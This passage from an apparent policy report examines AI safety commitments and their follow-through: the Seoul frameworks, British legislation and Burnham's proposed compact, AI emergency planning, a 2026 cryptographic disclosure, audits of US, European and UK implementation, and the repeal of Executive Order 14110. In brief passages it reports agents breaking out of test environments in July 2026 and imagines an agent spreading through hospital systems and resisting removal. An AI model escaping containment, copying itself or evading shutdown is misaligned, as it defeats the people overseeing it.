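In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments held a summit at which 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

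In the framework, each company had to explain how it would assess severe risks and at what threshold it would consider a risk intolerable unless reduced. Companies also promised to name who inside the organisation was responsible, and not to develop or deploy a model they could not keep below the threshold. On paper, this last promise is stricter than many laws because it covers development as well as release. But the companies choose the thresholds, and no public body has the job of deciding whether a model has crossed one.

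METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 of the 20 signatories with published frameworks by March 2025, a month after the deadline. The 12 included most of the best-known American developers, so the share of advanced models covered was probably higher than 60%. Mistral was among the signatories without one, but it later signed the EU's code of practice, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to give the AI Office a framework.

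Publishing a framework also doesn't guarantee that a company will follow it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, weeks before it published a safety report on the model. That August, about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be transparent. Google maintained that it was meeting its commitments. The British government, which had helped to organise the summit, announced no consequences, and the commitments didn't provide for any. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version and released it in August, also without penalty.

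A company can also change its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision under which it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it publicly acknowledge the change. One argument for the provision is that a careful company that stops while others continue may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But it also makes the promise weakest during a race, when governments would most like to rely on it.

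The commitments still let outsiders check whether companies had done what they promised. The parliamentarians could point to Google's promise rather than only say that it ought to publish more. The frameworks also gave legislators working examples to copy.

### Britain without an AI statute

Britain has no general AI law. The Labour Party won the 2024 election with a manifesto that promised rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. In evidence that the UK Parliament published in October 2025, a witness described the consultation on the resulting bill as delayed and expected the bill to be too narrow to cover systems such as ChatGPT. Existing laws on data protection, equality and consumer rights apply to AI, mostly once it is in use.

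In September 2026 a committee of both Houses of Parliament called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that powerful developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to prevent harm. Most of the report concerns present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. But according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee also wanted the bill to restrict the development of very powerful systems, including artificial general intelligence.

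The government's reply was due on 14 November, as Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) notes, and came out on 20 November. Ministers did not commit to a bill or an oversight body. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that they also did not agree to put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing. Ministers promised to keep the existing rules under review.

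The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had meanwhile produced a more detailed plan for severe risks. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. For example, nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable, and developers have no general duty to report dangerous incidents. The committee wants near misses reported too, and a regulator that could pause high-risk training, as the Society for Computers & Law explains. These measures would apply before a product exists. Rules that apply only at release would have come too late for the agents that broke out of their test environments in July 2026.

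The committee also asked for stronger safeguards before an "irreversible release". Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them, and a regulator cannot recall every copy.

On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it might improve itself without human direction. He relied partly on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, with much uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control them, and warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

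*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out what Burnham wants other countries to agree to. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should check how they manage those risks. AI should also serve good purposes and be kept from criminals. Burnham hopes the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, will adopt these points as a "Manchester Compact" at its summit that November. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which will oversee the opportunities and the risks.

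By the tests for a working commitment, this is a clear improvement on the 2021 strategy. Someone at the top of government is responsible for the risk, the compact has a target date, and a recent budget provided £500 million. But that sum also covers cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, and the announcement doesn't break it down. The statement gives ministers no new authority over developers and names no event that would require them to act.

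The compact needs support from governments that may not want it. The G20 works by consensus, and US President Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham accepted that action might have to start before the summit, but indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, for which Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports no timetable. One alternative is a private member's bill on artificial superintelligence, mentioned in Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, but such bills rarely become law without government support.

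The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the binding measure closest to completion. It would require essential services, data centres and some technology suppliers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would help with AI-assisted attacks on a water company, but it does not regulate how developers build or test models. It may also leave out parts of the state. In late November, what officials believe was an AI-assisted attack forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline. In response, the government promised an amendment committing it to review whether the bill should cover government services.

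### Plans for an AI emergency

An AI agent that had spread through hospital computers might copy itself elsewhere or interfere with attempts to remove it. An emergency plan could not assume, as a plan for a power cut can, that the fault would stay in one place while engineers worked on it. Officials would need to know in advance who can order a data centre to disconnect a system, how to reach the system's developer at night, and how hospitals would work without the computers they had to switch off.

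Britain has a crisis committee for general emergencies, known as COBRA, but ministers have not pointed to a published plan for loss of control over AI. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a peer who had served on COBRA took up the idea of a similar committee for AI that would anticipate problems (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The new Cabinet committee could do this work, but ministers discussing AI policy each month is different from a team rehearsing an emergency.

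China's leaders included AI safety in the national emergency plan they revised in February 2025, alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. This makes AI a recognised subject for emergency officials, but the plan is general and mentions AI only briefly, with no instructions for hospitals or data centres. The country's cyber rules are more specific. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. This applies whether or not AI was involved, which is useful when the cause is still unknown.

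The United States has published the most guidance on handling AI incidents, mainly as an extension of cybersecurity. In January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a playbook that companies can choose to follow when sharing information about attacks on AI systems. Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, agencies are to add AI to their existing procedures for responding to cyber incidents. These documents are better suited to incidents such as the hacking of a government chatbot than to a model evading its developer's control.

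Two American states have gone further by requiring incident reports by law. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including some involving loss of control, to the state's emergency services office. They usually have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law gives them about 72 hours, according to GCSP. An emergency office learns of the danger from such reports, but the duty to report doesn't give it a way to contain the system.

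### The cryptographic disclosure of December 2026

Late in 2026, governments had to respond to an AI discovery with serious security consequences. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they withheld the details. The official response had started earlier, before the public knew which companies were involved.

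The companies told the US government about the discoveries and worked with officials on what to disclose and when, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement. They had assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

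The NSA separately urged the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to move to post-quantum encryption faster. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the owners were to list where they depended on cryptography, require the new standards in their purchases and plan to replace hardware where necessary.

Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and "valid" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The government urged companies to change their encryption. Whitehouse also had to explain that the discovery was separate from research that Anthropic had published on 30 November,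 which the American statement had left unclear (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

| Role | Who filled it | Where the role came from |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the government | Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies' own decision, as far as the public record shows |
| Assessing the threat | Three US bodies with the companies; the NCSC for Britain | Existing cybersecurity work |
| Telling Britain | The NCSC's American partner | Intelligence cooperation |
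| Issuing instructions | The NSA, for sensitive networks | Its established responsibility for those networks |
| Advising everyone else | CISA, the NCSC and other officials | Existing cybersecurity work |

National AI strategies had little to do with these roles. The American statement built on a June 2026 executive order on cryptography that had already set deadlines for government systems. The AI Action Plan had called for the American testing institute to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, including cyber risks, so it anticipated that a model might reveal such a danger. But it did not assign anyone to assess a cryptographic discovery or instruct the owners of affected systems. Britain's 2021 AI strategy did not assign this work either.

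The response was easier because officials had already spent years planning to replace older encryption in case future quantum computers could break it. Under Britain's timetable, the most important services are due to move by 2031 and everyone else by 2035. Whitehouse considered these dates sufficient, though subject to review, and said that 70% of British internet traffic already had the newer protection (CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*). The discovery was unexpected, but it fell broadly within the scenarios officials had considered. Although the cause was new, their plan was useful because it dealt with the same consequence, the failure of encryption.

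This was also an easy case for voluntary disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on the same encryption as everyone else, and both moved their own change up to the first half of 2027. Telling the government did not require them to abandon a profitable product. A company that discovered a dangerous ability in a model it was about to sell would have a stronger reason to stay silent.

It is also unclear whether a law would have required the disclosure. The EU's duty to report serious incidents applies to harm that has occurred, and nobody had yet been harmed in this case. Legislators who want dangerous discoveries reported before they cause harm would need to include them explicitly.

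### Voluntary measures and binding duties

Voluntary measures can change as quickly as the technology. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had nine months to produce a framework, while the EU took years to negotiate its AI Act and then postponed important parts. A detailed law may also require the wrong precautions. If legislators had written rules in 2021 for chatbots that only produced text, those rules might not have covered agents that can operate a computer.

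Cooperation can give officials information that they wouldn't know to demand. The December disclosure depended on the companies recognising what their models had found and trusting the government with it. Regulating by law is also harder for Britain because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China and, as the Commons committee acknowledges, outside British jurisdiction. A strict British law could lead a developer to withhold its model from Britain while other countries used it, and agents running on the model could still attack British computers from abroad.

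However, companies may break voluntary commitments, like voluntary testing agreements, when keeping them is expensive. The late frameworks and late safety report under the Seoul commitments are small examples, though none of these lapses led to a known disaster. Binding rules also protect companies that want to be careful, since their rivals must accept the same delay.

A law helps only if its penalties are large enough. Suppose a company with a turnover of €30 billion finds a dangerous flaw, and repairing it would delay a release at a cost of €500 million. The highest EU fine is 3% of turnover, or €900 million. If the company cared only about money, the fine would make the repair worthwhile only if the chance of having to pay it in full exceeded

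500 ÷ 900 ≈ 56%.

South Korea's maximum fine would not change such a decision. An order to withdraw the model is a stronger deterrent because it removes the profit from the release. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that orders to stop using a system could hurt more than fines. A company would also weigh bad publicity, lawsuits and the loss of government contracts, with or without an AI law.

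Supporters of law and of voluntary cooperation have less to disagree about if the law sets the duty and leaves the method to guidance. The EU does this with its code of practice, which experts can revise faster than legislators can amend an Act. Australia's government announced a similar approach in November 2026. Under its proposal, developers of the most advanced models would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly, and a new regulator would enforce this. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that an Australian parliamentary committee also wants to stop regulators from using certain compulsory disclosures as grounds for a penalty, though they could still investigate independently. This protection would preserve some of the openness that supporters of voluntary cooperation fear losing.

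The case for binding rules is therefore strongest for access for testers, reporting of dangerous incidents and discoveries, and the power to stop a release. These measures don't depend on how a particular AI system is designed, so they should not go out of date quickly. Technical standards and testing methods do go out of date quickly, so governments can reasonably leave them to guidance that changes every few months.

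Even a well-designed duty to reduce the risk may require something that nobody yet knows how to do. The AI Security Institute found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. A developer of such a system might obey every order to test and repair it and still be unable to show that people could control it. The regulator would then have to decide whether to let the company continue, whereas a voluntary commitment like those made in Seoul would leave that decision to the company.

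## What audits of implementation have found

Checking whether a government has done what it wrote about AI means listing its promises and looking for evidence on each one. Researchers at Stanford University did this for the United States in 2022 and 2024. State auditors in 12 countries then used a shared questionnaire to compare their governments, and the British government assessed its own progress on a 50-point plan. Most of the items they checked concern how governments use AI or encourage others to use it, so the results bear on long-term risks only indirectly.

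### Counting 45 American requirements

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) reports the first systematic count of implementation in the United States. The country had no single national AI strategy at the time, so the paper covers three binding documents that together served a similar purpose: a 2019 executive order (an instruction from the president to federal agencies) on American leadership in AI, a 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020.

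The researchers went through the three documents and picked out every instruction to a federal body, such as "shall publish" or "shall consider". For each one they recorded the wording, the responsible body, the expected result and any deadline. They then sorted the instructions into three types:

- time-boxed: someone must produce a particular thing by a date;
- open-ended: someone must produce a particular thing, but there is no date;
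- ongoing: someone must keep doing something, often with no particular product.

In October and November 2022 the researchers searched public records and coded each requirement as implemented, not implemented or unknown. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology had to write a plan for federal work on AI standards and published one in August 2019, so that requirement counts as implemented. The government's personnel office had to create an official job category for AI specialists by July 2022 and did not, so that requirement counts as not implemented. Agencies also had to take part in joint bodies on trustworthy AI, but public records did not show whether they had, so the researchers coded this as unknown. Where the wording of a requirement was ambiguous, they gave agencies the benefit of the doubt.

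| Document | Requirements | Implemented | Not implemented | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leadership order (2019) | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Trustworthy AI order (2020) | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

These counts follow from the percentages in the article. The headings for "implemented" and "not implemented" seem to be swapped in its table, since according to the text, agencies missed all four of the Act's deadlines. The text also lists 11 implemented requirements, but only 12 fits both the total and the stated share of 27%. The researchers' headline, that they could verify fewer than 40% of the requirements, is therefore correct, though 27% is well below that threshold.

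Because 26 cases are unknown, the share delivered could be anywhere from 27% (12 of 45), if agencies carried out none of them, to 84% (38 of 45), if they carried out all of them. Officials may have acted without publishing anything, either to protect sensitive information or because they had no obvious place to announce it. That explanation is weaker where the requirement was to publish something, because an unpublished document doesn't meet the requirement even if it exists.

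Whether a requirement has a deadline strongly affects how it is coded. All seven requirements coded as not implemented had deadlines that had passed. Without a deadline, officials can always say the work is still under way, so a researcher who finds no evidence of implementation has to code the requirement as "unknown". Britain's 2021 promise to work with experts on preventing catastrophic AI risks would almost certainly be coded "unknown" too. A government could therefore reduce its recorded failures by making vaguer promises.

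Many of the requirements coded as implemented were also met late. The White House budget office issued its guidance on regulating AI about 16 months after the deadline, and a report on cloud computing for AI research was about as late.

Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that they weighted every requirement equally, although some matter much more than others. They published the result for each requirement so that readers can apply their own weights. They also note that few comparable studies exist outside AI, so it is hard to tell whether agencies handled these requirements any worse than non-AI ones.

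### Missing plans and incomplete inventories

The 2019 order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish a plan for approaching AI in their fields. The government had not said which agencies this covered. The researchers asked, received no answer and drew up their own list of 41. Only five of these, or 12%, had published a plan by November 2022. Even if the order covered only 20 agencies, including those five, the share with a plan would be 25%.

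Counting published plans was also a poor way to measure effort, because every plan counted equally whatever it contained. The Department of Energy published a plan with "None" written in every section. The health department listed 11 laws that let it regulate AI, 10 barriers to doing so and four regulatory actions it planned to take.

The 2020 order required most agencies to publish an inventory of their uses of AI every year. Of 220 agencies that might have been covered, 168 (76%) had no published inventory. Some of these may have had no AI to report, and the guidance did not say whether such agencies should file an empty list. Of 49 agencies that an earlier study had found using AI, 23 (47%) had no published inventory.

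The published inventories had gaps too. The Department of Homeland Security left out a facial recognition system that its border agency uses to check travellers, even though the agency had a public website about it. The housing department reported no relevant uses of AI, but the earlier study had found at least one.

An inventory is part of the first step of risk management. An agency that doesn't know where it uses AI can't check whether its AI systems make biased decisions or leak personal data. The missing inventories are therefore direct evidence about some present harms, but only those caused by the government's own systems.

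Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, along with unclear instructions. They can't rule out other explanations, such as agencies giving AI a low priority because it was far from their main work. After they released a first version of the study in December 2022, at least eight agencies published an inventory or an explanation. Publicity may have helped, but the researchers warn that it might also lead agencies to produce documents just to be counted.

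### More plans by late 2024, but little money

A second Stanford study looked at requirements in an October 2023 executive order and the budget office's guidance on it. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer and publish either a plan for complying with the guidance or a statement that it did not use the kinds of AI covered. The guidance included minimum practices for managing risks from AI that could affect people's safety or rights.

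*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) draws on a search of public sources on 266 agencies up to 20 October 2024, budget requests, and interviews with some chief AI officers. Among 35 major and large independent agencies, 33 had publicly named a chief AI officer and 30 (86%) had published a plan or statement. The paper compares the 86% with the 12% that had published plans under the 2019 order.

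The improvement is real but smaller than the difference between those two percentages. The earlier figure covers a different group of agencies, and the later one includes statements that an agency used no relevant AI. Only 22 of the 35 agencies (63%) had published anything by the deadline. When the researchers counted smaller units as part of their parent departments, 64% of all agencies had responded by October.

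The White House budget office had made compliance easier to achieve and check by giving agencies a template for the plans and a standard web address for publishing them. Wang and colleagues also report that senior officials paid much more attention to these requirements than to the earlier ones. American agencies were therefore able to comply at a higher rate than they had in 2022.

The plans' contents were less impressive. The researchers scored the 42 full compliance plans against 18 criteria they had reconstructed from the budget office's template. The figures below include the plans' coverage of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content).

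| What the agency described in its plan | Agencies (of 42) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An internal body to oversee AI | 37 | 88% |
| Internal guidance on generative AI | 25 | 60% |
| Safeguards and oversight for generative AI | 14 | 33% |
| How those safeguards work in practice | 9 | 21% |

Fewer agencies addressed the items closer to risk treatment. Nearly every agency had created a committee, but only about a fifth explained how they would stop generative AI from causing harm. The Social Security Administration, one of the more specific agencies, had blocked general staff access to outside generative AI services to keep employees from disclosing sensitive data.

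Of the 80 chief AI officers whom agencies had publicly named, 71 (89%) were already serving in another demanding job, such as head of information technology or head of data. Some interviewees said this made sense in a small agency, where AI might not fill a full-time post. In larger agencies, some officers thought a dedicated role would be better. A named officer passes the test for a risk owner, but may have only a few hours a week to spend on the risk.

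Outside the Department of Defense, agencies requested little money to support the officers' work, with requests averaging $270,000. The Department of Defense asked for $435 million for its chief digital and AI officer, whose job is much broader. Only 20 agencies requested staff to support their officer and, apart from Defense, they asked for between one and nine posts each. General technology budgets may also have funded some AI work, but the researchers could not separate out that spending.

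Wang and colleagues warn of "compliance theater", in which agencies put formal compliance ahead of real leadership in AI innovation. They measured formal compliance and could not judge whether the new officers and committees improved safety. President Trump rescinded the underlying order the month the study appeared, so the figures cover duties that soon changed.

### The Government Accountability Office's 94 requirements

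In September 2025, GAO published a list of 94 current AI requirements that applied across the federal government or affected all of it. GAO drew them from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. It described the requirements but did not test whether agencies had met them, so the list is not an update of the Stanford count.

Most of the requirements concern using, buying and promoting AI, or hiring people who understand it. For example, agencies must keep inventories, appoint chief AI officers and publish AI strategies. A few are closer to general risk management, such as the requirement to maintain a framework for managing the risks of AI systems. The AI Action Plan is not among the 14 documents, and GAO describes its contents as recommended actions, so the count of 94 excludes the plan's passages on controlling and testing advanced AI.

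The same report gives a more useful measure of delivery, the share of audit recommendations that agencies carried out. In December 2023, the auditors found that some agencies' AI inventories were incomplete or inaccurate and that other duties remained unfinished. They made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of the recommendations (11%) between them, and the other 16 had carried out none. Agencies had also been unable to write plans for following the budget office's AI guidance until the office issued it.

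In a separate check, however, the same audit office examined 13 requirements on AI management and staffing that were due by March 2024 and found all of them fully implemented, according to Wang and colleagues. Neither result is a fair estimate of how often American agencies keep their promises about AI. The 35 recommendations covered work that agencies had already failed to finish, so a low implementation rate is less surprising. The 13 requirements were tasks assigned to particular agencies, with close deadlines, under an order that the White House was following up.

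### Twelve audit offices with one questionnaire

A supreme audit institution is the independent state body that checks how a government spends money and carries out policy. Twelve members of EUROSAI, the European organisation of these institutions, worked together on its *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026). They came from Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. Israel's office coordinated the work, which ran from May 2024 to December 2025.

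The audit offices chose nine topics by vote, from national strategies and budgets to staff and language technology. They turned these into more than 92 questions with yes-or-no, numerical or open-ended answers. The coordinators grouped the open-ended answers under common terms. Some offices could not answer every question, and countries define terms such as "AI budget" differently.

The governments had often set up institutions before working out how to fund or direct them:

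| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Is there an approved strategy devoted to AI? | Yes in six of 12 countries |
| Is there a defined AI budget? | Yes in five of 11 countries |
| Is there a body responsible for oversight? | Yes in every country |
| Are there published guidelines? | Yes in about half |
| Is there a shortage of AI experts? | Yes in every country |

With so few countries, one different answer can change a main finding. For example, if one more country had a defined budget, the finding would change from "fewer than half" to "more than half". The finding that every country has an oversight body is firmer, but it gives little information about what those bodies do. About half the countries had no published guidelines for officials putting an AI system to use.

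In the other six countries, ministries paid for AI out of wider budgets, as the OECD also found in many EU states. The auditors complained that this makes it hard to compare the spending with the strategy's priorities. Five countries did break down their spending. Computing power often received the largest share, while regulation and governance were usually among the smaller items where governments listed them at all. A small share may still be enough, because writing rules costs less than building supercomputers.

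The performance measures are more troubling for risk management. Many governments reported that AI had made their work more productive, but EUROSAI found that their indicators measured efficiency more than risk, service quality or how well the AI models performed. A benefits office could report that AI had halved claim processing time without counting how many people it had wrongly refused. Officials were well aware that AI systems could leak data, but mandatory security rules were less consistent.

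Lithuanian officials drafted an AI strategy in 2019, but the government never approved it and it did not become a planning document. Someone who counted only published texts might therefore credit the country with commitments that nobody had the authority to carry out. Israel pursued a separate AI initiative instead of a comprehensive strategy. The auditors describe this approach as more siloed, meaning that it focuses on particular government projects and does less to coordinate ministries, universities and companies.

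Even so, Israel ranked well on several international indexes of AI readiness and innovation, as did France and Switzerland, which both have approved strategies. A dedicated strategy therefore doesn't seem necessary for building AI capacity. Comparing these three countries can't establish whether a strategy helps, because all of them already had strong research and skilled workers. The indexes measure capacity and innovation, so a high rank isn't evidence that a government manages AI risks well.

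The auditors examined how well governments were prepared to adopt AI. They asked about ethical and legal risks under the topic of regulation, but none of the nine topics was catastrophic risk, loss of control or AI's effects on society. The finding that probably matters most for long-term risk is that every country lacked AI experts. A government needs them to test an advanced model just as much as to build a chatbot for taxpayers.

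### Britain's 38 out of 50

Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan consists of 50 recommendations by Matt Clifford, a technology investor. The science and technology department's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (DSIT, 2025) gives the government's answer to each and a delivery date. The government agreed to 47, partly agreed to two and responded to the remaining one, on copyright, with a consultation. A year later it said it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50.

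The plan is mainly about economic growth, and none of the 50 recommendations mentions loss of control. Five have a reasonably direct connection to risk:

| Recommendation | What the government promised in January 2025 | What it reported in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5: reduce the security and sustainability risks of AI infrastructure | To explain its approach in a computing strategy | A computing roadmap and research on secure AI computing |
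| 23: expand the AI Safety Institute's research | To confirm funding, consult on a law for the most powerful models and make the institute a statutory body | £240 million, more than 100 researchers and 30 advanced models tested |
| 25: fund regulators to improve their AI skills | To identify what regulators need and how they will reduce AI risks | Two funds, of £3.6 million and £8.9 million |
| 26: include safe AI innovation in guidance to regulators | To stress it where relevant | Guidance issued, with regulators' plans to follow |
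| 29: support ways of checking that AI systems are trustworthy | To seek more money and explore other options | An £11 million fund, due to open in spring 2026 |

Only recommendation 23 deals with the most advanced models. The institute changed its name a month after the government's response, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told MPs that "AI Security Institute" better described its work (Parallel Parliament (2025)). The UK Government progress report lists money, staff and tests, which count as follow-through, but does not mention the promised consultation on a law or the plan to make the institute a statutory body. The government could therefore show that it had funded study of the risk as promised, but not that it had delivered the measures that could have given someone power over it.

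The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation, and MLex's *Regulatory aspects of national AI plan partially complete, UK govt says* (2026) similarly reports that only some of them were complete. That share doesn't measure progress on risk, because some of the unfinished work would mostly make life easier for companies. The firm's examples include copyright reform and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of products that current rules hold back. The firm also writes that stronger AI legislation was not among the previous year's commitments. Clifford had not recommended it, but the government had promised the consultation in its response to his recommendation 23.

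The government assesses whether it has "met" its own commitments, which were sometimes much weaker than the recommendations behind them. For example, Clifford recommended that the government reduce the security risks of AI infrastructure, but officials promised only to set out how they would address them. The government could keep that promise by publishing a strategy, even if data centres stayed as vulnerable as before. For 20 of the 50 recommendations, the date in the delivery column was for an update or further details, not for a finished result.

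The score is also harder to interpret because eight of the 50 recommendations had delivery dates after January 2026. The government could therefore have completed fewer than 50 without being late. The other 42 were already due in some form. Even if all 38 completed commitments were among those 42, at least four were behind schedule.

The government assessed its own progress on the AI action plan. The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* reports that the prime minister's data science team built the public dashboard that tracks the actions. The technology department, which was responsible for most of them, had also created a unit to report on progress to its own minister. Nothing in the progress report indicates that an outside auditor checked the results.

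In *Delivery must now be the focus of the UK’s AI Opportunities Action* (2026), the industry body techUK describes the 38 commitments as "marked as met" and argues that the real measure of success will be whether businesses and public services use AI widely. That would be a better measure of results than a count of finished actions, but it would not show whether any risk had fallen, and wider use could increase some risks.

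In 2021 the government promised to set up horizon scanning for AI safety, but its progress report the next year did not mention it. Recommendation 32 of the new plan also calls for horizon scanning, but to find out what AI can do and where the government could use it. Marking this action as complete would not show whether anyone was looking out for dangers.

The count can also miss action on a societal risk. Alongside its progress report, the government announced a Future of Work Unit to study how AI affects employment and advise on when new policies are needed. The unit was not part of any of the 50 recommendations, so a score out of 50 does not count it.

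### From inventories to long-term risks

A government's inability to list its own AI systems is some evidence that it won't manage the risk of losing control of advanced AI. Both tasks need technical staff, a responsible official and cooperation between departments, and auditors found all of these in short supply. An inventory is also the easier task. If agencies failed to produce one when a binding order required it, a vaguer promise in a national strategy won't be enough by itself to make them manage the harder risk.

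But governments may give the harder task to better people. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 researchers and far more money than a typical American chief AI officer, and its work does not depend on other agencies finishing their inventories. Ministers may also care more about a possible catastrophe than about routine paperwork. A government's poor record in managing its own use of AI is therefore only weak evidence of how a specialised body with its own budget will perform.

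A good implementation record is also an unreliable guide to how well a government manages risk. An agency can name an officer, publish a plan and set up a committee without being able to judge whether a new model would resist being shut down. Britain could complete all 50 actions in its plan and still have no one with the power to delay a dangerous release, because none of the actions involves granting that power.

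The American figures also changed too quickly to be applied to another country's promises about another kind of risk. Publication of AI plans rose from 12% to 86% in about two years, although the two figures are not strictly comparable.

The United States provides at least one direct test. Congress required an assessment of catastrophic risks, including those from AI, and it came out about ten months late. Stanford researchers found similar delays in ordinary AI work. However, this is a single case, and it concerns a report, not a measure that makes disaster less likely.

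These audits therefore support a modest conclusion about long-term risk. A promise is unlikely to be enough on its own, even when it is legally binding, and agencies do better when someone senior checks on them and they know exactly what to produce. The audits don't support anything more precise, so neither the 27% from the first Stanford study nor the 76% from Britain's dashboard is an estimate of the chance that a government will keep its promises on loss of control.

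A direct audit would start with the passages on long-term risk in each strategy and trace what officials did about each one. Researchers using only public records would have to code many of the outcomes as unknown, because the promises are vague and some of the work is secret. State auditors can often see papers that outsiders can't, and could ask who would order a dangerous system to be shut down and when that person last rehearsed the shutdown. The 12 audit offices could have chosen such questions in 2024, but voted for other topics.

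## Whether commitments survive a change of government or priorities

A government can carry out a commitment in full and then withdraw it, so durability (how long a commitment stays in force) is separate from delivery. Suppose a minister promises to rehearse an AI emergency every year and holds the first rehearsal on time. An auditor who checked after the first year would find the commitment fully delivered, even if a successor then cancelled the remaining rehearsals.

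Work on long-term risks may have to outlast several governments. If a commitment had a 70% chance of surviving each four-year term, and the terms were independent, its chance of lasting 20 years would be

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%.

The 70% figure is hypothetical, but it shows how quickly moderate odds shrink. The United States is the clearest real case. One president issued an order that turned broad concerns about AI into more than 100 tasks, and the next president revoked it within 15 months of its issue.

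### From broad concerns to dated tasks

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, opens with concerns as general as those in many national strategies. President Biden warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, bias and disinformation, displace workers and endanger national security. The order's definition of a dangerous general-purpose model is more specific and includes, as one of three examples, a model that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

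Biden then assigned named officials tasks concerning such models. Within 90 days, the Secretary of Commerce had to require developers to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of safety tests, including any on whether a model could copy itself. Until the department set its own criteria, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

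This duty had an owner, a defined task, a deadline and legal authority. Britain's 2021 promises on long-term risk lacked most of these. The computing threshold also triggered reporting, but the reporting provisions did not require anyone to act on a worrying result.

Other officials had deadlines too. The Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for banks on AI-related cyber risks. NIST, the federal standards agency, had 270 days to write guidelines for testing models. Agencies responsible for critical infrastructure had to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days and at least once a year after that.

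The Biden White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (October 2024) announced that agencies had completed all of the first year's actions on schedule. Developers had reported safety tests and training plans to the Commerce Department. The new AI Safety Institute had begun testing models before release under agreements with two developers, and agencies had hired more than 250 AI specialists.

This was the government's own assessment. Stanford HAI and two partner groups kept a public tracker that compared official statements with outside evidence. In January 2024 the White House reported that the Commerce Department had implemented the reporting duty, but the researchers marked it "in progress", partly because the department had not disclosed which companies had to comply. They last updated their findings in June 2024, so the tracker cannot be used to check the claim made that October.

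Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024) predicted that agencies would have carried out most of the order before a new president could repeal it. Brad Carson, a former Obama administration official who led an AI policy group, argued that it would make no sense for the next president to discard the work and start over. It was plausible that agencies would finish most of the work in time, but their progress did not prevent the order's repeal.

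### What ended in January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new administration. *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists the AI order 59th among 78 actions to revoke. Its statement of purpose covers diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and regulation in general, but does not mention AI.

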